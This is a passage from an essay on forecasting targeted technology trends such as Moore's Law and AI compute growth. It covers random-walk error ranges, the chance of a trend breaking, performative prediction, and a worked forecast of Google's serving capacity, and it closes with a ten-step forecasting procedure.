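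Computer hardware has been much less steady than our example with K = 0.1. We calculated the ranges below by applying the uncorrected formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for each full record.

| Technology | Average yearly change in log cost | K | One standard deviation after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | a factor of 1.8 |
| DRAM memory | −0.45 | 0.38 | a factor of 2.5 |
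| Hard disk drives | −0.58 | 0.32 | a factor of 2.2 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | a factor of 1.4 |

DRAM has the widest range in the table, although memory makers followed a common schedule for much of its history. That schedule was for capacity, and a target for one quantity doesn't necessarily keep another, such as price, steady.

Across all 53 technologies, those that improve faster also have larger scatter, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly improvement. Nobody knows why. AI compute grows faster than almost anything in the sample, so its forecasts would need very wide ranges if this relation held. It may not hold, because the sample covers only unit costs, while a company can increase its compute just by buying more chips.

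### What a target does to the formula

A simple model of a targeted trend treats growth as a weighted average of the target and what would have happened without it:

g_t = w × g* + (1 − w) × u_t

The target rate is g*, and u_t is the untargeted growth in year t. The weight w runs from 0, when the target has no effect, to 1, when the organisation hits it exactly. The equation applies only while the organisation has the resources for the effort required. Growth rates are yearly changes in the natural logarithm, so a rate of 0.35 means doubling about every two years.

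Suppose (with invented numbers) that untargeted growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that w is 0.75. Because the target doesn't vary, measured growth has a standard deviation of only 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. With 20 years of data, putting K = 0.05 into the formula gives a five-year range of a factor of 1.13 either way, compared with 1.65 for K = 0.20. The target makes the range much narrower, even though the technology is no easier to improve.

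The target also hides a gradual slowdown. If the target rate is 0.35 and untargeted growth falls from 0.35 to 0.15 over ten years as the easy improvements run out, measured growth falls only from 0.35 to 0.30. The doubling time rises from 2.0 to 2.3 years, which most people would attribute to ordinary scatter. Without the target, it would have reached 4.6 years. If the money then runs out, growth drops at once from 0.30 to 0.15.

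We can estimate w by comparing the scatter before and after the trend became a target. If K fell from 0.20 to 0.05, then w is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 0.75. This assumes that nothing else reduced the scatter. It also requires a decent record from before the target, which hardly exists for AI companies.

Managers can also change which statistical model fits. If a company makes up for each bad year by spending more in the next, it keeps returning to its old trend line, so shocks stop accumulating and a straight line fits better than a random walk. A company that only keeps up a yearly rate doesn't make up lost ground, so its shocks still accumulate. The random walk gives the safer range in both cases, because even a company that has been returning to its trend line may stop spending the money to do so.

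Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used longer records, up to the 16 years that they could test well. This is a reason to use long records, but there is a limit for a targeted trend, because a record that begins before the target was set mixes two different processes.

### Adding the chance of a break

To allow for a break, we add a yearly chance h that the organisation loses its ability to meet the target, and slower growth afterwards. Suppose again that the quantity doubles every two years, K is 0.05, and we have 20 years of data. After a break, the quantity doubles every six years. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume any break comes at the start of a year.

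| Break | Growth over five years |
|---|---|
| At the start of year 1 | 1.8-fold |
| At the start of year 2 | 2.2-fold |
| At the start of year 3 | 2.8-fold |
| At the start of year 4 | 3.6-fold |
| At the start of year 5 | 4.5-fold |
| None | 5.7-fold |

The chance of a break in year k is h × (1 − h)^(k−1), and the chance of no break in five years is (1 − h)^5. We weight the rows by these chances, give each one the formula's standard deviation of 0.125, and take the middle of the resulting distribution and the range that holds 90 per cent of it.

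| Yearly chance of a break | Chance of a break within five years | Central forecast | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.7-fold | 4.6 to 6.9 |
| 2% | 10% | 5.6-fold | 2.9 to 6.9 |
| 5% | 23% | 5.4-fold | 2.0 to 6.8 |
| 10% | 41% | 5.0-fold | 1.8 to 6.7 |

Adding a 5 per cent yearly chance of a break hardly changes the central forecast, but it cuts the low end of the range by more than half. Someone who needs at least fourfold growth would look safe if the forecast ignored this risk, but including it shows roughly a one in five chance that growth will fall short.

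The low end also depends on the growth rate after the break. If growth slowed to a doubling every four years instead of every six, a 5 per cent yearly chance of a break would give a low end of 2.6 instead of 2.0. The untargeted rate is a natural choice for the rate after the break, but some trends have slowed to less than that. Intel's clock speeds nearly stopped rising when the company moved its engineers to other work.

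The yearly chance of the trend breaking is harder to choose, because a long run of success is weak evidence that the chance is low. A trend with a 14 per cent chance of breaking each year would still survive 20 years about one time in twenty (0.86^20), so 20 smooth years don't rule out a chance that high. The evidence is weaker still because people are more likely to study trends that survived. I'd run the forecast with at least two values and show each result.

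One could reasonably object that this counts breaks twice. Farmer and Lafond didn't model breaks, but their records include some, so their correction for larger errors already partly covers them. They conclude that breaks aren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That may be true for ordinary technologies, but their correction multiplies K, which a target has already made too small. In our example, the correction widens the 90 per cent range only to between 4.3 and 7.4, which still excludes every outcome in which growth breaks within the first four years.

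Trends can also speed up. Chip generations came faster in the 1990s, and disk capacity grew faster than the target IBM had set. Where competitors are catching up or a cheaper method is near, the forecaster should also include a chance of faster growth, smaller than the chance of a slowdown. This raises the top of the range.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Companies read forecasts, and a forecast can become their next target. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any sufficiently authoritative forecast and so change the outcome.

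Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper that same year, replied that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. Simon considered elections, where a published poll may win votes for the leader or the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the argument with a response function R, which gives the outcome that follows each published forecast. A forecast f is correct if R(f) = f. On a square plot of R, with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, these correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A curve that runs from the left edge to the right without a gap must touch this diagonal somewhere, so at least one correct forecast exists.

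If publishing a forecast of f per cent yearly growth leads to actual growth of R(f) = 10 + 0.5f per cent, only a forecast of 20 per cent comes true. A forecast of 40 per cent leads to growth of 30 per cent, and a forecast of 10 per cent leads to growth of 15 per cent.

This is the weighted average from before, with the forecast as the target, w = 0.5 and untargeted growth of 20 per cent. If w is less than 1, only a forecast equal to the untargeted rate comes exactly true. If w equals 1, every forecast the industry can afford to meet comes true. In that case, an accurate forecast shows that the industry followed it, but is almost no evidence of how well the forecaster understood the technology.

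Growth can jump in response to a small change in a forecast, because a company either builds a factory or doesn't. Suppose that growth is 20 per cent if the forecast is 30 per cent or more, because companies relax, and 40 per cent if the forecast is lower, because they are alarmed. No public forecast can then be right. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved model economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases.

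Sociologists define a self-fulfilling forecast more strictly than the chip industry does. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Robert Merton coined the term in 1948 for an initially false belief that changes behaviour in a way that makes it true. By that definition, Moore's Law was self-fulfilling only if growth would have been slower without it, and Kelly and Brock disagree about whether it would have been.

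### Why a stable forecast may not be the best one

Machine learning researchers study the same problem. For example, a bank's prediction that a customer will default can raise the customer's interest rate and so make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of good forecast. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast has a smaller error on the data that the first one produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when we judge each forecast on the data that forecast would produce.

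They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.7 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. If the forecast is 0.75, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75, so the forecast is exactly right and therefore stable. Its average squared error is still 0.1875, because a coin that lands heads three times in four is hard to predict. The average squared error is lowest, at about 0.183, when the forecast is about 0.83. That forecast overstates the chance of heads, which rises only to 0.77, but the error falls because the coin has become more predictable.

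Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the error this way "steering", as opposed to "learning". They compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the data that follow from a stable forecast never contradict it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters who may choose their forecasts partly at random can always find well-calibrated ones efficiently, however people respond. But such forecasts can be nearly useless. For example, a coin might become fair if the forecast is 50 per cent heads, and land heads nine times in ten if the forecast is 90 per cent. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the 50 per cent forecast doesn't help anyone guess the next toss.

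An industry usually wants more from the "best" forecast than a small error. The chipmaker and toolmaker in the earlier example could get stuck on a three-year schedule that neither preferred. A forecast of three-year steps would have been stable and kept coming true. Nobody could have learned from past data that a two-year forecast would also have come true if everyone had believed it.

Refitting the trend every few years doesn't quickly correct a mistaken forecast either. Suppose untargeted growth is 20 per cent, w is 0.75, and the industry adopts a forecast of 40 per cent. Growth is then 35 per cent, so planners lower the next forecast to 35, and growth falls to about 31. Each revision removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the forecast needs five revisions to get within five percentage points of the untargeted rate. At one revision every three years, as on some chip roadmaps, that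 takes 15 years.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between private and public forecasts. A private forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so an analyst whom no chipmaker reads can leave out the effect of publishing their own forecast. The analyst still has to allow for the effect of forecasts that chipmakers do read.

### Leading machines and Google's fourfold goal

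Google aims to double its serving capacity every six months, which means fourfold growth a year. To judge how much of that growth hardware could supply, we can compare it with the trends in AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines built from 2019 to early 2025, and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up.

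| Property of leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit operations a second) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |

If Google's hardware grew at the same 2.5 times a year, the company would need another factor of 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 a year from sources such as more efficient models, software that wastes less of each chip, or more machines. Over five years, the hardware would provide 98-fold growth, and the other sources would have to provide a little more than tenfold. Company-owned machines grew faster, at 2.7 times a year, which would lower the extra factor to about 1.5.

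Vahdat's remark about software implies a somewhat larger gain from outside the hardware, at least twofold a year. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the goal isn't absurd. Power matters more, because if Google had no additional power and only the 1.34-fold yearly gain in performance per watt, it would need a threefold gain each year from everything else.

The size of a company's largest machine is a poor guide to its total computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus, so a company that builds two machines instead of one doubles its new capacity without changing the size of its largest machine. OpenAI's total power roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the power of leading machines doubled. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies towards training one model across several sites. If so, the largest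 machine could stop growing while total capacity keeps growing.

The dataset also covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. It has few of Google's TPUs, because Google publishes little about where it installs them. The performance figures are theoretical peaks, and how well a system serves users may depend more on its memory or on its performance in shorter number formats.

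The performance of the single most powerful machine has also grown unevenly. By Pilz and colleagues' figures, it rose only sevenfold in the five years from June 2019 to June 2024, then eightfold in the next nine months, when xAI built Colossus with 200,000 chips. Over the whole period, it grew by a factor of 2.0 a year, well below the 2.5 from the fit to all 57 machines. If we treat the six steps in that record as yearly changes, K is about 0.8, and the random-walk formula gives a five-year range of a factor of ten either way. A whole company's capacity should vary less, because early finishes at some sites offset delays at others.

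The 90 per cent intervals in the table are much narrower than that because they cover only uncertainty about the past growth rate, not future shocks or breaks. Using 2.4 to 2.7 times a year as a forecast range would give between 80-fold and 143-fold growth in five years, which is far too narrow a range. The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting year. Some machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend, and Pilz and colleagues say that including earlier machines would probably lower the growth in chip numbers.

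### Epoch AI's training series

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the compute used to train the largest models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2018 to 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. This is close to Google's rate, but it doesn't confirm that fourfold growth in capacity is normal, because Epoch's series counts the total calculation in one training run, while Google's goal concerns how many requests it can answer at once.

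Training compute can grow faster than machine performance because developers also train for longer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the performance of leading company machines grows by a factor of 3.0 a year, if each machine uses its fastest number format, and that the length of training runs grows by a factor of 1.4. Together, these make training compute grow by a factor of 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. Runs can't keep lengthening by a factor of 1.4 for many more years, because the largest runs in 2030 would last about 16 months and their chips and methods would be out of date by the time they finished.

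Pilz and colleagues' data stop in March 2025, before Google set its goal. They extrapolate to a machine in June 2030 that has two million chips, costs $200 billion and draws nine gigawatts. They think companies can probably find the chips and the money, but doubt that one site can get enough power. Epoch AI took on the dataset and planned to update it regularly, so forecasters can refit the trends on newer machines, and should do so before relying on a rate more than a year old.

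### A three-year forecast for Google

I forecast Google's serving capacity from late 2026 to late 2029. The tokens that Google processes for outside developers grew about 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so I use a growth rate of fourfold a year while the effort lasts. One year of data isn't enough to estimate K, so I assume a standard deviation of 0.5 over three years, a factor of 1.65 either way. The other numbers, about breaks, are also assumptions.

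To estimate the growth rate after a break in the trend, suppose Google stops increasing its purchases. In the earlier example of frozen purchases, the hardware stock grew 2.5-fold in three years. If software also improves capacity by half each year, it multiplies capacity by about 3.4 over the same period. Total capacity then grows a little over eightfold, which is close to doubling each year.

I set the yearly chance of a break at 20 per cent, far higher than in the chip example, because Google can't keep doubling its spending for long.

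| When growth breaks | Chance | Growth by late 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 20% | 8-fold |
| After one year | 16% | 16-fold |
| After two years | 13% | 32-fold |
| Not within three years | 51% | 64-fold |

If there were no chance of a break in the trend, the forecast would be 64-fold growth, with a 90 per cent range of about 28 to 146. Allowing for a break lowers the central forecast to about 37-fold and changes the range to about 6 to 120. Google would miss its target about half the time even without a break, so the added risk of one leaves it with roughly a 27 per cent chance of meeting or beating the target over the three years.

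If the yearly chance of a break in the trend is 10 per cent instead of 20, the central forecast rises to about 52-fold, but the low end rises only to about 7-fold. Plans for power lines or chip supplies based on the low case would therefore be much the same. The forecast for hardware alone is much lower, about eightfold with no break and 2.5-fold with an immediate break, because the rest of the growth comes from software.

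### When plans repeat the forecast

Companies' spending plans are weak grounds for narrowing such a range, because the companies presumably made them partly in the expectation that compute would keep growing as it had. Pilz and colleagues do something similar when they judge whether a $200 billion machine is feasible. They cite Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, Amazon's to spend more than $100 billion, and the $500 billion Stargate project. These plans show that companies are willing to spend on that scale. But if a company reads a forecast that extends the trend and plans to match it, the plan isn't a second reason to believe the forecast.

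Announcements from several companies are weaker evidence that a trend will last if the companies all relied on the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a trend has an even chance of lasting five years, and that a company is twice as likely to announce a big plan if the trend will last as if it won't. One announcement raises the odds to two to one, or 67 per cent. Three announcements based on independent information would raise them to eight to one, or 89 per cent. If all three companies relied on the same published forecast, the odds should be no higher than two to one.

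Forecasting methods can also have correlated errors. One alternative to extending a trend over time is Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods on past technologies and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

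If n estimates each have standard deviation σ and their errors have pairwise correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Suppose four estimates of future compute each have a standard deviation of 0.4. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of 0.37, only slightly lower than that of a single estimate.

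Sarma and colleagues value capital investment as a signal because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". They also treat agreement between independent forecasting methods as a stronger signal than any one method. Both points are fair, but investment and compute-based forecasts aren't independent, because the forecasts already include investment and investors read forecasts. Investors with money at stake have good reason to be careful, but they may be relying on the same information as the forecasters.

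Plans do contain new information when they reflect something the forecaster didn't know, such as a company's unpublished orders, or when they commit money that is hard to take back. A signed power contract makes future capacity more likely, even if the company signed it only because it believed a forecast. In the model, that evidence should lower the chance of a break, because it suggests the effort will last. It shouldn't also raise the growth rate.

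### The steps in order

1. Write down the quantity, its unit, whose it is, and the date of the forecast. Keep the capacity of a company, the size of its largest machine and the compute in one training run apart.
2. Find the earliest and latest dates when the trend could have become a target, and split the record at each.
3. Convert the figures to natural logarithms. From the years before the target, calculate the average yearly change and its standard deviation, K. If there are too few years, borrow K from similar technologies and say so.
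4. Calculate the ordinary range from K²(τ + τ²/m), and multiply the standard deviation by about 1.3 to 1.4 because good and bad years tend to come in runs.
5. Compare growth and scatter before and after the target. If the scatter shrank, keep the larger K unless there is a good reason to think that the technology itself became more predictable.
6. Work out what the target will require in each future year in money, power and chips, and compare it with what the organisation can get.
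7. Choose a yearly chance of a break and a rate of growth afterwards, using the answers to step 6. Include a chance of faster growth if competitors or a new method make it plausible.
8. List the evidence by where it came from. If two items rest on the same forecast, count them once.
9. Weight the outcomes by their chances and give the central forecast with a 90 per cent range. Repeat the calculation with a lower and a higher chance of a break, and show how far the range moves.
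10. Save the forecast with its date and assumptions. Redo it when the budget changes, even if the trend is still on schedule, and score it when the date arrives.
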